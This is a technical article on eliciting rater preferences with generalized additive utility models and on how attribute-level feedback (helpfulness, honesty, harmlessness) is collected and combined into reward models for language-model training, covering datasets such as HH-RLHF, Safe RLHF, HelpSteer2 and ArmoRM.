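In the most direct version of the procedure, raters state the probability that would make them indifferent. In 2007 Braziunas and Boutilier replaced this with four types of yes-or-no question, which they consider easy to explain to non-experts. The examples below are for the same rater, with 111 (helpful, honest and harmless) as the reference outcome. A combination's local value is its position between the factor's two anchors, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

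| Type | Example | What "yes" implies |
|---|---|---|
| Local comparison | All responses are harmless. Do you prefer an unhelpful, honest one to an unhelpful, dishonest one? | In factor {h,t}, the local value of 01 is at least that of 00 |
| Local bound | All responses are harmless. Do you prefer an unhelpful, honest one to a 40% chance of a helpful, honest one and a 60% chance of a helpful, dishonest one? | In factor {h,t}, the local value of 01 is at least 0.4 |
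| Anchor comparison | Do you prefer a helpful, dishonest, harmless response to a helpful, honest, harmful one? | The worst anchor of {h,t} is at least as good as the worst anchor of {h,s} |
| Anchor bound | Do you prefer a helpful, dishonest, harmless response to an even gamble between the best and worst of all outcomes? | The worst anchor of {h,t} is at least halfway up the full scale |

This rater would say yes to all four. Comparisons are easier to answer than bound questions, but they only reveal an order. Each bound question halves the remaining range if it is asked at the midpoint, so four of them narrow a local value from between 0 and 1 to an interval of width 1/16.

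Anchor questions are global because each anchor is a complete outcome. With $m$ factors, there are $2m$ anchors to place on the scale. If the reference outcome is the worst of all, it is also the worst anchor of every factor, so only $m$ anchors remain to be placed. The same is true if the reference outcome is the best of all. Overlap between factors doesn't increase the number of global questions, since an additive utility with $m$ attributes, each counted as a factor, needs just as many.

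### The procedure applied to eight outcomes

The factors in the example are {h,t} and {h,s}. The conditioning set of {h,t} is {s}, so the analyst asks about helpfulness and honesty among harmless responses. The conditioning set of {h,s} is {t}, so questions about helpfulness and harmlessness concern honest responses. Gambles between each factor's anchors give these local values:

| Levels of the factor's two attributes | Local value in {h,t} | Local value in {h,s} |
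|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 00 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A value of 0.25, for instance, means the rater is indifferent between an unhelpful, dishonest, harmless response and a gamble with a 25% chance of 111 and a 75% chance of 101.

The analyst still has to put the two columns on one scale. The best anchor of both factors is 111. The worst anchor is 101 for {h,t} and 110 for {h,s}. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst may assign 5 to 111 and 0 to 110. The analyst then uses one global question to find the utility of 101. The rater is indifferent between 101 and a gamble with a 20% chance of 111 and an 80% chance of 110, so the utility of 101 is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1. Factor {h,t} therefore runs from 1 to 5 and factor {h,s} from 0 to 5.

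Writing $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the local values, the full utility is

$$u(h,t,s) = 1 + 4\,v_1(h,t) + 5\,\big[v_2(h,s) - v_2(h,1)\big].$$

The term for {h,t} already includes the effect of helpfulness among honest, harmless responses, so the subtraction avoids counting it twice. For outcome 100 the formula gives 1 + 0 + 5(0 − 1) = −4, and for 000 it gives 1 + 1 + 5(0.2 − 0.6) = 0. Both values are correct, although the rater never answered a question about either outcome.

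An analyst can easily forget the subtraction. Suppose the analyst converted each column to utilities, added the two, and deducted 5 so that 111 kept its value. Every unhelpful response would then score 2 points too low, because the loss from being unhelpful would count twice. Outcome 001 would score 0 and outcome 101 would score 1, although the rater prefers 001, with utilities of 2 and 1. Any scoring scheme that adds two overlapping judgements, such as "helpful and honest" and "helpful and safe", can double-count the shared attribute in this way. With more factors, inclusion-exclusion determines the corrections, and Braziunas and Boutilier give a search over the graph of factors that lists the terms needed.

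Because the two factors share an attribute, outcome 011 occurs in the questions about both. Moving from 111 to 011 lowers utility by half the range of {h,t} and by 0.4 of the range of {h,s}, so the range of {h,t} must be 4/5 that of {h,s}, which matches the anchors. Overlapping factors can thus be calibrated against each other, provided that a change in the shared attribute matters to the rater. Braziunas and Boutilier instead take all anchor utilities from global questions. Factors that share no attribute, directly or through a chain of other factors, cannot be calibrated this way.

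### When local questions leave something out

In the example, every "local" question specifies all three attributes, so the rater has at least as much to consider as in a global comparison.

That changes when there are attributes outside the conditioning set. Suppose tone, length and formatting also matter, and each is a factor of its own:

$$u = u_1(h,t) + u_2(h,s) + u_3(\text{tone}) + u_4(\text{length}) + u_5(\text{formatting}).$$

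A question about {h,t} still specifies three attributes, although there are now six. A question about tone specifies only tone, because its conditioning set is empty. Braziunas and Boutilier cite 1978 marketing research for the claim that people can meaningfully compare outcomes on no more than five or six attributes, so full descriptions become hard to compare at about this size.

The number of attributes a question must specify depends on how the factors overlap. If the value of extra length depends on how helpful the response is, the analyst must replace the length factor with {h, length}. Length then joins the conditioning set of {h,t}, and questions about helpfulness and honesty have to specify four of the six attributes. If helpfulness interacted with every other attribute, all questions about factors containing it would be global, meaning they would have to specify all six.

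Braziunas and Boutilier illustrate the calculation with seven numbered attributes and the factors {1,2,3,6}, {1,2,7}, {2,4}, {4,5} and {5,6}. The conditioning set of {4,5} is {2,6}, so a question about that factor specifies four attributes. The conditioning set of {1,2,3,6} is {4,5,7}, so a question about that factor specifies all seven. Even within one utility function, then, questions about some factors can involve only a few attributes while questions about others involve every attribute.

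### Gambles over complete outcomes

Gonzales and Perny's earlier questionnaire consists of gambles over complete outcomes. The analyst arranges the factors in a tree, in which neighbouring factors share attributes, and starts with a factor at the edge. The analyst works out its whole subutility, removes it and moves on to another edge factor. Fixing certain values at zero in advance prevents utility from moving between the terms, so each answer determines one unknown number.

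Some sets of factors, such as {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,1}, form a loop instead of a tree. Gonzales and Perny then merge factors, in this case into {1,2,3} and {1,3,4}. Larger factors need more questions, but the analyst can skip those whose answers follow from earlier ones.

Gonzales and Perny regard complete outcomes as an advantage, and they cite the probabilities of 0.505, 0.467 and 0.519 as evidence that answers about a subset of attributes are hard to interpret. Braziunas and Boutilier accept that neighbouring attributes matter, but they fix only those. In Gonzales and Perny's gambles, most attributes have the same level in every outcome, so the rater has only a few differences to weigh, which narrows the practical difference between the two methods. The rater still has to read the other attributes, which is a burden with 26 attributes but not with three.

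Complete outcomes may even be the more natural format for chatbot raters, who read whole responses anyway. Two responses that differ in only a few respects correspond to the options in such a gamble.

### Experiments with car rental and apartments

Braziunas and Boutilier first tested their method on the car-rental problem. Its 26 attributes have two to nine levels each and allow almost 62 billion combinations. The utility function has 13 factors of at most five attributes each, and 378 numerical parameters. A program simulated the users by drawing utility functions at random and answering the questions accordingly.

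The elicitation system started with a probability distribution for each unknown local value. It then asked local bound questions, choosing each one by how much it was expected to improve the final recommendation. Braziunas and Boutilier tried three kinds of starting distribution, with 30 simulated users for each, and measured how far the recommended car fell short of the best one. After 50 questions, this error had fallen by at least half in all three cases. Random questions reduced it by at most 20%, even after 100 questions. Some starting distributions were much more informative than others, so the error before any questions ranged from about 2% to about 13% of the best car's utility.

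This is good evidence that a well-chosen local question is much more useful than a random one. It is weaker evidence about the procedure as a whole, because the system knew all the anchor utilities from the start and needed no global questions. The simulated users also never made mistakes, and their preferences satisfied GAI by construction.

The task was also easier than training a reward model. To recommend a car, the system only has to find one close to the best and can ignore how a customer would rank the cars they would never rent. A reward model must score poor responses as well as good ones, because a language model in training produces both and learns from the differences. We therefore can't infer from the 50 questions how many it would take to learn the entire utility function.

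In 2007 Braziunas and Boutilier dropped the starting probabilities and used minimax regret instead. The maximum regret of a recommendation is the most utility a user could lose by accepting it, given their answers so far. The system recommends the option with the lowest maximum regret, then asks about a parameter that could reduce it further. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues introduced this way of choosing questions in their 2006 paper, *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*. They found that it worked much better than always halving the largest remaining uncertainty, because it ignores parameters that cannot affect the recommendation. Braziunas and Boutilier designed their four types of question because they thought earlier work of this kind had neglected what the terms of a GAI utility mean.

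They tested several mixtures of these questions on the car-rental problem and on a database of 186 apartments, which had eight attributes, five factors and 156 parameters. The users were again simulated, and the results are averages over 20 random draws. For car rental, regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions with every mixture except local comparisons alone. Local comparisons were very effective for roughly the first ten questions but then fell behind, which makes sense because ranking two combinations does not show how far apart they are.

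Only the mixtures that included anchor bound questions reduced regret to zero. Without them, the system cannot determine how much one factor matters relative to another, however much it learns about each. The purely local mixtures did as well as they did partly because every simulation began with upper and lower limits on the anchor utilities. A developer who starts without such limits would need global questions sooner.

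Simulations cannot show whether people understand such questions. *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2010) reports a study in which forty people used UTPREF, a system that helps students find rental accommodation. UTPREF keeps an incomplete GAI model of each user's preferences and makes recommendations by minimax regret. The study examined how well the system found good options and whether users understood and accepted the minimax regret criterion. It also examined whether questions that are valid under GAI produce more accurate assessments, which matters most for chatbot raters. A valid question has to state the levels of the conditioning set, and people may overlook or misread them.

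*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* presents a system that learns a user's utility from pairwise comparisons of rental properties, without factors chosen by hand. It first compresses each property's many features with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns a shorter description from which it can reconstruct the original. On data from two European cities, this improved the final accuracy of pairwise rankings by 12%. But such compressed features normally have no names, so an analyst could not ask a rater to hold one fixed.

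### Choice frequencies instead of gambles

Gambles are awkward for chatbot raters, who would have to imagine a 40% chance of one response and a 60% chance of another. They are also open to a theoretical objection, since strong psychological evidence shows that people's choices under risk depart systematically from expected utility. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty* cites this evidence and shows that the standard elicitation process can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, which describes such choices better.

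Developers can instead use the Bradley-Terry model to infer strength of preference from how often raters choose each answer. In the example, the four harmless outcomes, from best to worst, are 111, 011, 001 and 101, with utilities of 5, 3, 2 and 1. When raters compare neighbours on this list, they choose the better response 88%, 73% and 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2, 1 and 1. These add up to a full range of 4. Outcome 011 is 2 above the bottom, so its local value is 0.5, the same value that the gambles produced.

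Comparing neighbours works better than comparing the two anchors directly. The better anchor would win 98% of the time, which corresponds to a utility difference of 3.9. A 99% win rate would correspond to a difference of 4.6, and it takes a great many answers to distinguish the two rates.

Since log-odds are already in units of utility, anchor questions might seem unnecessary. But this only works if raters are equally consistent in all types of question. If $\beta$ measures consistency, the probability of choosing A over B is

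$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(A) - u(B)]\big),$$

and the log-odds reveal $\beta$ times the difference in utility. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 for overall judgements and for questions about {h,s}, but 2 for questions about {h,t}, perhaps because raters find those easier. The log-odds for {h,t} double, and its range appears to be 8 instead of 4. A developer who took these figures at face value would give outcome 101 a utility of 5 − 8 = −3, which is below the 0 of outcome 110. The rater in fact prefers 101.

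This error doesn't affect the local values, because doubling every difference within a factor leaves the ratios between those differences unchanged. Only the factor's weight relative to other factors is wrong, and a global comparison can reveal this. The mistaken utilities imply that the rater would choose 101 over 110 only 5% of the time, while the true figure is 73%.

In practice, raters will probably not be equally consistent on local and global questions. The main argument for local questions is that people can answer them more reliably than global ones. If so, $\beta$ is higher for local questions, and their log-odds are not directly comparable with those of overall preferences. The 2007 workshop paper by Braziunas and Boutilier also warns that purely local elicitation without calibration across factors risks severely misrepresenting a person's preferences, because utility can move between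 overlapping terms.

A developer could therefore use local comparisons to learn the local values within each factor, and a smaller set of global comparisons to estimate one multiplier per factor. The six attributes above would need five multipliers. This correction assumes that raters are equally consistent throughout a factor. If they agreed about blatant lies but were inconsistent about misleading omissions, a single multiplier for {h,t} could not correct for both.

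### Keeping all else equal in a text

A question about rental cars can leave out the colour, but a chatbot response always has some tone, length and format, which a rater will notice. Developers can make a local comparison by describing outcomes in words, as in "both answers are harmless; one is thorough but contains a false claim, and the other is brief and accurate". They can also write edited pairs, which are two versions of one response that differ only in the attributes of the factor in question.

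Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. For a question about {h,t}, one version might give complete, accurate instructions. The other might replace a true remark about vinegar with an invented laboratory test of about the same length, and leave the instructions unchanged. Editors must keep both versions harmless, because harmlessness is in the conditioning set and its reference level is "harmless". They can choose any level for tone, length and formatting, as long as each is the same in both versions.

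An edit meant to change one attribute can easily change others. A more helpful answer tends to be longer, and if raters care about length, their choices will reflect both helpfulness and length. An editor can trim the longer version, or the developer can estimate the effect of length from separate pairs and subtract it. Subtraction is valid only if length is a factor of its own, because otherwise its effect depends on the levels of other attributes.

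An accidental change in the conditioning set can cause a larger error. Suppose the invented claim tells the user to mix the vinegar with bleach, which releases toxic gas. The edit then takes the response from 111 to 100 instead of 101, and its utility falls by 9 instead of 4. The developer would attribute the whole loss to dishonesty. Separate raters could first check that only the intended attributes differ in each pair.

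It may be impossible to write a response with some combinations of attributes. A request for help with a bank robbery may have no response that is both helpful and harmless, yet the factor {h,s} includes that combination. Choosing a different reference outcome doesn't remove it, because the reference levels only apply to attributes outside the factor. A question can still describe the combination in words, but raters may not be able to imagine such a response.

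Descriptions give raters the level of each attribute, so the answers show only how raters weigh the attributes. Descriptions are quick to produce, but "somewhat honest" may not mean the same to every rater. Edited pairs use actual text instead, so they can help a reward model learn to recognise a false claim as well as how much it matters. However, a rater may not notice the false claim, and then their choice doesn't show how much they value honesty.

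Both formats differ from showing a rater two ordinary responses and asking which is more honest. Those responses can also differ in harmlessness and every other attribute, and the rater's answer can help a reward model detect honesty but not determine how much weight to give it.

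## How attribute-level feedback on language models is collected

Developers who collect feedback on separate attributes usually show raters ordinary responses and ask which is more helpful, or how correct each one is. They rarely edit the responses so that only one factor varies, or tell raters to assume that all else is equal. Most of their questions are therefore not local comparisons, and are about attribute levels instead of preferences.

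The two kinds of question can have opposite answers. The rater in the earlier examples gives an honest but harmful response a utility of 1 if it is unhelpful and 0 if it is helpful. This rater names the helpful response when a developer asks which of the two is more helpful, but chooses the unhelpful one 73% of the time when asked which is better. Judgements of levels can train a reward model to identify the levels in a response, but the developer has to learn the value of each level some other way.

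### Separate comparisons for each attribute

Bai and colleagues collected HH-RLHF, a widely used early dataset of this kind. Raters chatted with a language model and chose between two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with their own tasks and picked the "more helpful and honest" response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The dataset grew to about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

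The helpfulness question covers helpfulness and honesty, {h,t}, in a single judgement and leaves harmlessness unspecified. Most responses in everyday conversations are presumably harmless, so the question is close to a local comparison with harmlessness at its reference level. The harmlessness question has no similar default for helpfulness and honesty. Two answers to a request for a robbery plan can differ in both of these as well as in harm, and the instructions don't hold either fixed.

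The two sets of comparisons come from separate conversations, so nobody judged the same pair of responses on both helpfulness and harm. The data therefore don't show how much helpfulness a rater would give up for less harm. Training one reward model on both sets puts them on a common scale only if raters are equally consistent in judging helpfulness and harm.

The interface recorded strength of preference, which could have helped with scaling, but Bai and colleagues used it only to drop the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice conveys only the direction of a preference. Standard RLHF has to infer strength from how the model generalises across comparisons, and asking raters for it directly takes extra effort.

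Separate sets of comparisons for each attribute let a developer train on one attribute alone. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes starting with models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, then training them to be harmless by other means.

### Two judgements on the same pair

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), raters first labelled each response in a pair as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then ranked the two responses by helpfulness and, independently, by harmlessness. One prompt asked how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-structured answer should rank higher on helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks should rank higher on harmlessness.

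A rater judging helpfulness independently is supposed to ignore any harm in the complete answers, whereas in a local comparison both answers would be equally harmful. Dai and colleagues learned in early consultations that raters might find artificially separated attributes hard to understand, and wrote guides to explain them. Raters then agreed with each other more often about helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) than about overall preference (62%). This suggests that the separate questions were clearer, but not that the overall preference can be reconstructed from raters' answers to them.

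Dai and colleagues trained two models on these judgements. A reward model $R$ learned helpfulness from the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A cost model $C$ learned harmfulness from a loss with extra terms for the safety labels. If $y^h$ is the more harmful response and $y^s$ the safer one, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y^h)-C(x,y^s)\big)-\log\sigma\big(l_h\,C(x,y^h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(l_s\,C(x,y^s)\big),$$

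where each label $l$ is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The extra terms amount to comparing each response with an imaginary one exactly on the border of safety, whose cost is 0. This gives the cost a meaningful zero, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores lack.

Reinforcement learning aims to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The algorithm maximises $R-\lambda C$, raising $\lambda$ while the model is too harmful and lowering it once the model is within the limit.

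At any point in training, this is an additive reward with two terms, but raters do not determine the weight $\lambda$. It depends on the limit that developers choose and on how harmful the current model's responses are, so it can change during training even if raters' priorities stay the same. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced the two aims as well as the adjustable weight. This favours an adjustable weight as a training technique, but the experiment did not test whether either kind of weight matches raters' own trade-offs.

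The weight matters because neither model measures value. If raters correctly pick the longer of two responses 95% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model of length will score the responses about 3 apart, even if nobody cares about length. Similarly, $R$ and $C$ reflect how reliably raters can tell responses apart. Overall preferences could show how to convert between $R$ and $C$. Dai and colleagues collected overall preferences for their first-round responses, but used them to train a conventional reward model as a baseline.

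Later projects mostly kept this way of collecting data. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a larger effort that collected separate helpfulness and harmlessness preferences and labelled harm on four levels, from 0 to 3. Other researchers changed the optimisation. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts a response as safe only if its own cost is at most 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses the lack of a formal guarantee that a trained model will satisfy the safety constraint. These changes affect how strictly training enforces safety, but add no information about how raters trade safety off against helpfulness.

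### Ratings on several scales

Raters can also grade each response instead of choosing between two. For *HelpSteer* (2023), trained contractors rated responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected ratings from 0 to 4 on the same attributes for two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three people rated each response, compared with one in *HelpSteer*. They graded both responses to a prompt in sequence, which helped them give the better response a suitably higher score. Quality control removed about half of the ratings.

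Ratings record the level of each attribute. A comparison shows only that response A is more correct than response B, and both could be excellent or both terrible. With ratings, a developer can describe each response as an outcome, such as "helpfulness 3, correctness 4, coherence 4, complexity 1, verbosity 2". Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with five outputs to predict these ratings, using squared error as the loss.

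Five attributes with five levels each allow 3,125 combinations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset does not represent them all equally. The original HelpSteer data were also uneven. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of responses had the top score for helpfulness and only 8% had the bottom one. Interactions between attributes are harder to estimate when some combinations are rare.

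The ratings also don't show how much a point of coherence is worth compared with a point of correctness, or whether going from 0 to 1 matters as much as going from 3 to 4. Helpfulness comes closest to an overall rating, and Wang and colleagues treat the other attributes as influences on it, so a developer could use it to estimate weights for the other four. But its correlation with correctness is 0.94, so a reward that adds the two as if they were separate would probably count much of the same quality twice. HelpSteer3, a later dataset in the series, relies on overall preferences between pairs of responses.

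### Attribute judgements plus an overall preference

MultiPref, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, asks raters to compare two responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and to say which they prefer overall. When raters judge one attribute, the responses may also differ on the others, but an analyst can estimate how much each attribute contributes to the overall preference.

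Pairs in which the attributes conflict are the most informative. If A is more helpful, B is more harmless and the two are equally truthful, the overall choice shows which advantage matters more to the rater. A vote for A reveals little about how the rater weights the attributes if A is better on all of them. Comparisons also have a limitation, which is that they do not record the level of each attribute. "B is more harmless" could mean that both responses are safe and B is slightly more cautious, or that B is a refusal and A is a bomb recipe. Raters may trade helpfulness against harmlessness very differently in those two cases.

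The AI company Reflection collected both attribute ratings and overall preferences for its first open-weight model, Beam. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), people rated responses from 1 to 5 on nine attributes: safety, correctness, constraint following, intent understanding, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone. They also compared each response overall with one from another model. Five people labelled each pair, and Reflection averaged the labels from the three who agreed most. It repeated the exercise every two weeks with 200 to 300 prompts.

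This is the right kind of data for fitting a GAI utility, but each batch is small. Nine attributes form 36 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels. A few hundred prompts could be enough to roughly estimate nine weights, but not a separate subutility for every pair.

### Rubrics scored criterion by criterion

A rubric divides the judgement further, often into criteria written for a single prompt. If a user asks for a summary of a rental contract, one criterion might be that the summary gives the notice period and another that it stays under 200 words. A person or a language model checks each criterion separately. Reflection bought prompts that contain many requirements, with an average of about 22 criteria per prompt, and used a language model to check the criteria.

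A rubric score is usually the sum of the weights of the criteria that the response meets. This assumes plain additivity, and the rubric's author sets the weights rather than estimating them from choices between responses. Summing can also penalise the same flaw twice if two criteria overlap. For these prompts, Reflection used a non-additive rule, rewarding only responses that met every criterion.

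None of these designs fixes a conditioning set. They differ more in what raters judge and in whether anyone records an overall preference:

| Data | What raters judge | Overall preference | How the judgements become a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Which response is more helpful and honest, or which is more harmful, in separate conversations | No | One reward model learns from both sets |
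| Safe RLHF | Which response is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether each is safe | Only for a baseline | Reward minus an adjustable multiple of cost |
| HelpSteer2 | Level of each response on five attributes | No, but helpfulness comes close | The developer chooses a rule for combining five scores |
| MultiPref | Which response is better on each of three attributes | Yes | An analyst can fit weights to the overall preferences |
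| Beam, open-ended chat | Level of each response on nine attributes | Yes | A language model tuned to human judgements gives one verdict |
| Beam, task rubrics | Whether the response meets each criterion | No | Full reward if it meets every criterion, otherwise none |

### Fixed weights

Once a model can score several attributes, the simplest way to get a single reward is a weighted sum. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, fitted the weights to overall preferences. They prompted a language model to score each response on 13 features, including factuality, readability, bias and excessive length. They rescaled each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and then fitted a logistic regression to people's choices:

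$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c} \lambda_c\,\big[r_c(x,A)-r_c(x,B)\big]\Big).$$

Here $r_c$ is the score on feature $c$ and $\lambda_c$ is its weight. The fourteenth feature is the number of words in the response. To test the method, Go and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses, and a language model then compared the pick with a random response. On HH-RLHF prompts, the pick won 74% of the time with the weighted features and 59% with a conventional reward model built on the same language model. The advantage was much smaller on prompts from a second dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, where the figures were 58% and 56%.

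Fitting the weights to overall preferences resembles using global comparisons to set the scale of each factor. But the formula is more restrictive than an additive utility, because it gives every one-point step in a feature the same value. It also rules out interactions. If interactions exist, the fitted weights will depend on which responses are in the data.

Suppose the rater from the earlier examples compares honest responses that differ only in helpfulness. Helpfulness is worth 2 if both responses are harmless and −1 if both are harmful. If 90% of the pairs are harmless, the rater will choose the helpful response 82% of the time, and the fitted weight will be 1.5. If half the pairs are harmless, the rater will choose it 57% of the time, and the fitted weight will be 0.3. The same preferences produce different weights depending on the mix of pairs, and neither weight matches the actual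 value of helpfulness in any pair, which is either 2 or −1.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one model with an output that learns from overall preferences and five others that learn from HelpSteer2 attribute ratings. The reward can be the overall score, the plain average of the attribute scores, or a mix of the two. The overall preferences improve the model's internal representation of responses but do not determine how the attributes are weighted. In a plain average, an extra point of verbosity raises the reward as much as an extra point of correctness, so padding an answer raises its score if the other ratings stay the same.

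Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, object to a further practice, which is to search for the weights that perform best on a benchmark. This risks leaking test data into the model. Their own method needs no search. A language model rates responses on ten safety rules, such as the prevention of discrimination, and each rule $k$ gets the weight

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

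where $\tau$ is normally 2 and $H_k$ is the entropy of the rule's ratings, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible scores. With two rules whose entropies are 0.5 and 1.5, the weights would be 0.62 and 0.38.

This formula is based on the finding that rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which response people preferred, with correlations of −0.84 on HH-RLHF and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF. These correlations are strong, but they come from only ten rules, and the pattern does not have to hold for every rule. For example, if every preferred response passes a pass-or-fail rule and every rejected one fails it, the ratings are split evenly and entropy is at its maximum, yet the rule predicts every choice. A rule that all responses pass has zero entropy but doesn't help predict which response people prefer.

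Even where the pattern holds, entropy at best indicates how reliable a rule's ratings are, not how important the rule is, since raters may care a great deal about a rule that is hard to apply. The method of Li and colleagues is therefore additive with fixed weights, like that of Go and colleagues, but it does not use overall preferences to set the weights.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights are a poor fit for a chatbot that answers both maths questions and dangerous requests. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model whose weights change with the prompt. ArmoRM first learns to predict ratings on 19 attributes from eight datasets. Converting ratings into binary choices loses detail, because a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

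Most of the attribute scores rise with verbosity. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, chosen so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. A small neural network, the gating network, then reads the prompt and assigns the weights. The reward is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{19} w_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big],\qquad w_i(x)\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i(x)=1.$$

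The verbosity correction relies on a statistical property of the responses rather than on preferences, so it may remove something raters want if they value detail for its own sake.

ArmoRM's gating network learns from overall preferences in ten datasets, using the Bradley-Terry formula with score differences multiplied by an adjustable $\beta$ that starts at 100. The multiplier compensates for ArmoRM's small score differences, which *reward-lens* (2026) reports are typically 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 4 to 10 for a conventional reward model. With a multiplier of 100, a difference of 0.05 becomes log-odds of 5.

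ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks the better response first. The Bradley-Terry model it builds on scored 83.6. But ArmoRM was also trained on extra ratings and preference data, so the gain may not come from its attribute weights alone.

Prompt-dependent weights, as in ArmoRM, can differ between prompts, but the reward for responses to any one prompt is still an ordinary weighted sum. Suppose a user asks how to rob a bank. More useful detail would improve a response that explains the penalties and suggests where to get help with debts, but it would make a response that gives a plan worse. If the weight on helpfulness should be 2 for the first response and −1 for the second, no single weight is right for both. ArmoRM could at most set the weight near zero, which would also remove the reward for a more useful refusal.

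This matters for training because reinforcement learning usually compares responses to the same prompt. A GAI factor {h,s} could represent the interaction within a single prompt.

### A recent production recipe

Reflection uses no explicit weights for open-ended chat. It used its human ratings and overall preferences to calibrate a language model as a judge, by trying many versions of the instructions and measuring the judge's agreement with people. With the resulting nine-attribute rubric, the judge agreed with human raters better than they agreed with each other. During reinforcement learning, a model with this rubric compares each new response with a fixed reference response and gives one of five verdicts, from strongly unfavourable to strongly favourable. Reflection converts the verdict to a number between 0 and 1 and subtracts a penalty for length. It also multiplies the reward by penalties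 for withholding content and for adding needless content, such as unnecessary follow-up questions.

The judge weighs all nine attributes at once, so its verdicts can reflect interactions that a weighted sum would miss. But it has no subutilities to inspect, so a developer would have to test how it trades off safety and coverage, for instance with edited pairs.

Reflection also found that the weights behind people's overall preferences changed as Beam improved, with coverage mattering most for early versions and focus becoming more important later. This could be an interaction, if people care more about focus once an answer is complete. An additive utility could produce the same pattern if the last step in coverage is worth less than the first, or if later responses differed less in coverage. Whatever the cause, weights fitted to an early version of a model can become outdated, which is a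 reason to keep collecting overall preferences.

A statistical analysis of the nine ratings found one dominant quality factor, which had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference. Reflection describes this result as consistent with the Bradley-Terry model. The dominant factor shows that these responses tended to get good ratings on several attributes together, but it doesn't show that people's preferences are additive.

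Reflection's automated judge predicted that Beam would beat a rival model, GLM-5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%. The judge was therefore accurate on average for this pair of models, though errors in how it trades off particular attributes could have cancelled out.

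## How much rater effort attribute-level questions save

Asking about attributes could save rater effort in two ways. If preferences satisfy generalized additive independence (GAI), developers have fewer numbers to estimate from raters' answers. And because raters spend most of their time reading, asking several questions about the same text produces more answers per hour. Only the first saving depends on GAI, and nobody seems to have measured that saving on language-model feedback.

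### Counting the numbers to learn

Suppose each attribute has five levels. One is the reference level, so an attribute that doesn't interact with any other needs four numbers, one for each remaining level. An interaction between two attributes needs 4 × 4 = 16 more. With $n$ attributes, $k$ levels and $q$ interacting pairs, the total is

$$1 + n(k-1) + q(k-1)^2,$$

where the 1 is the utility of the reference outcome.

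| Attributes | Interacting pairs | Numbers to learn | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 13 | 125 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | 125 |
| 3 | All 3 | 61 | 125 |
| 6 | None | 25 | 15,625 |
| 6 | 3 | 73 | 15,625 |
| 6 | All 15 | 265 | 15,625 |
| 10 | All 45 | 761 | 9,765,625 |

The figure of 45 also follows from the local procedure. Factors {h,t} and {h,s} have 25 combinations each, and five outcomes occur in both.

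These totals include the constant and the scale of the utility function. Preferences over gambles determine neither, so an analyst can fix two of the numbers in advance. Bradley-Terry scores have a fixed scale and an arbitrary constant, so the analyst can fix only the constant, which leaves 12 numbers for an additive utility over three attributes.

The saving from GAI is modest with three attributes, because a utility that allows all three pairs to interact still needs about half as many numbers as the full table. It can be much larger with six attributes. For example, if helpfulness interacts with honesty, harmlessness and length, while tone and formatting don't interact with any other attribute, the utility needs 73 numbers instead of 15,625.

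These counts give a rough estimate of how many comparisons raters would need to make. Suppose two outcomes differ by 1 in utility, so that raters choose the better one 73% of the time. The standard error of the estimated difference after $n$ comparisons is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, so it takes about 80 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.25. If every number needed its own 80 comparisons, the six-attribute utility would take about 5,800 and the full table 1.25 million. With three attributes and two interactions, the utility would take about 3,500 and the full table about 9,900. Good designs need fewer because one comparison can help estimate several numbers.

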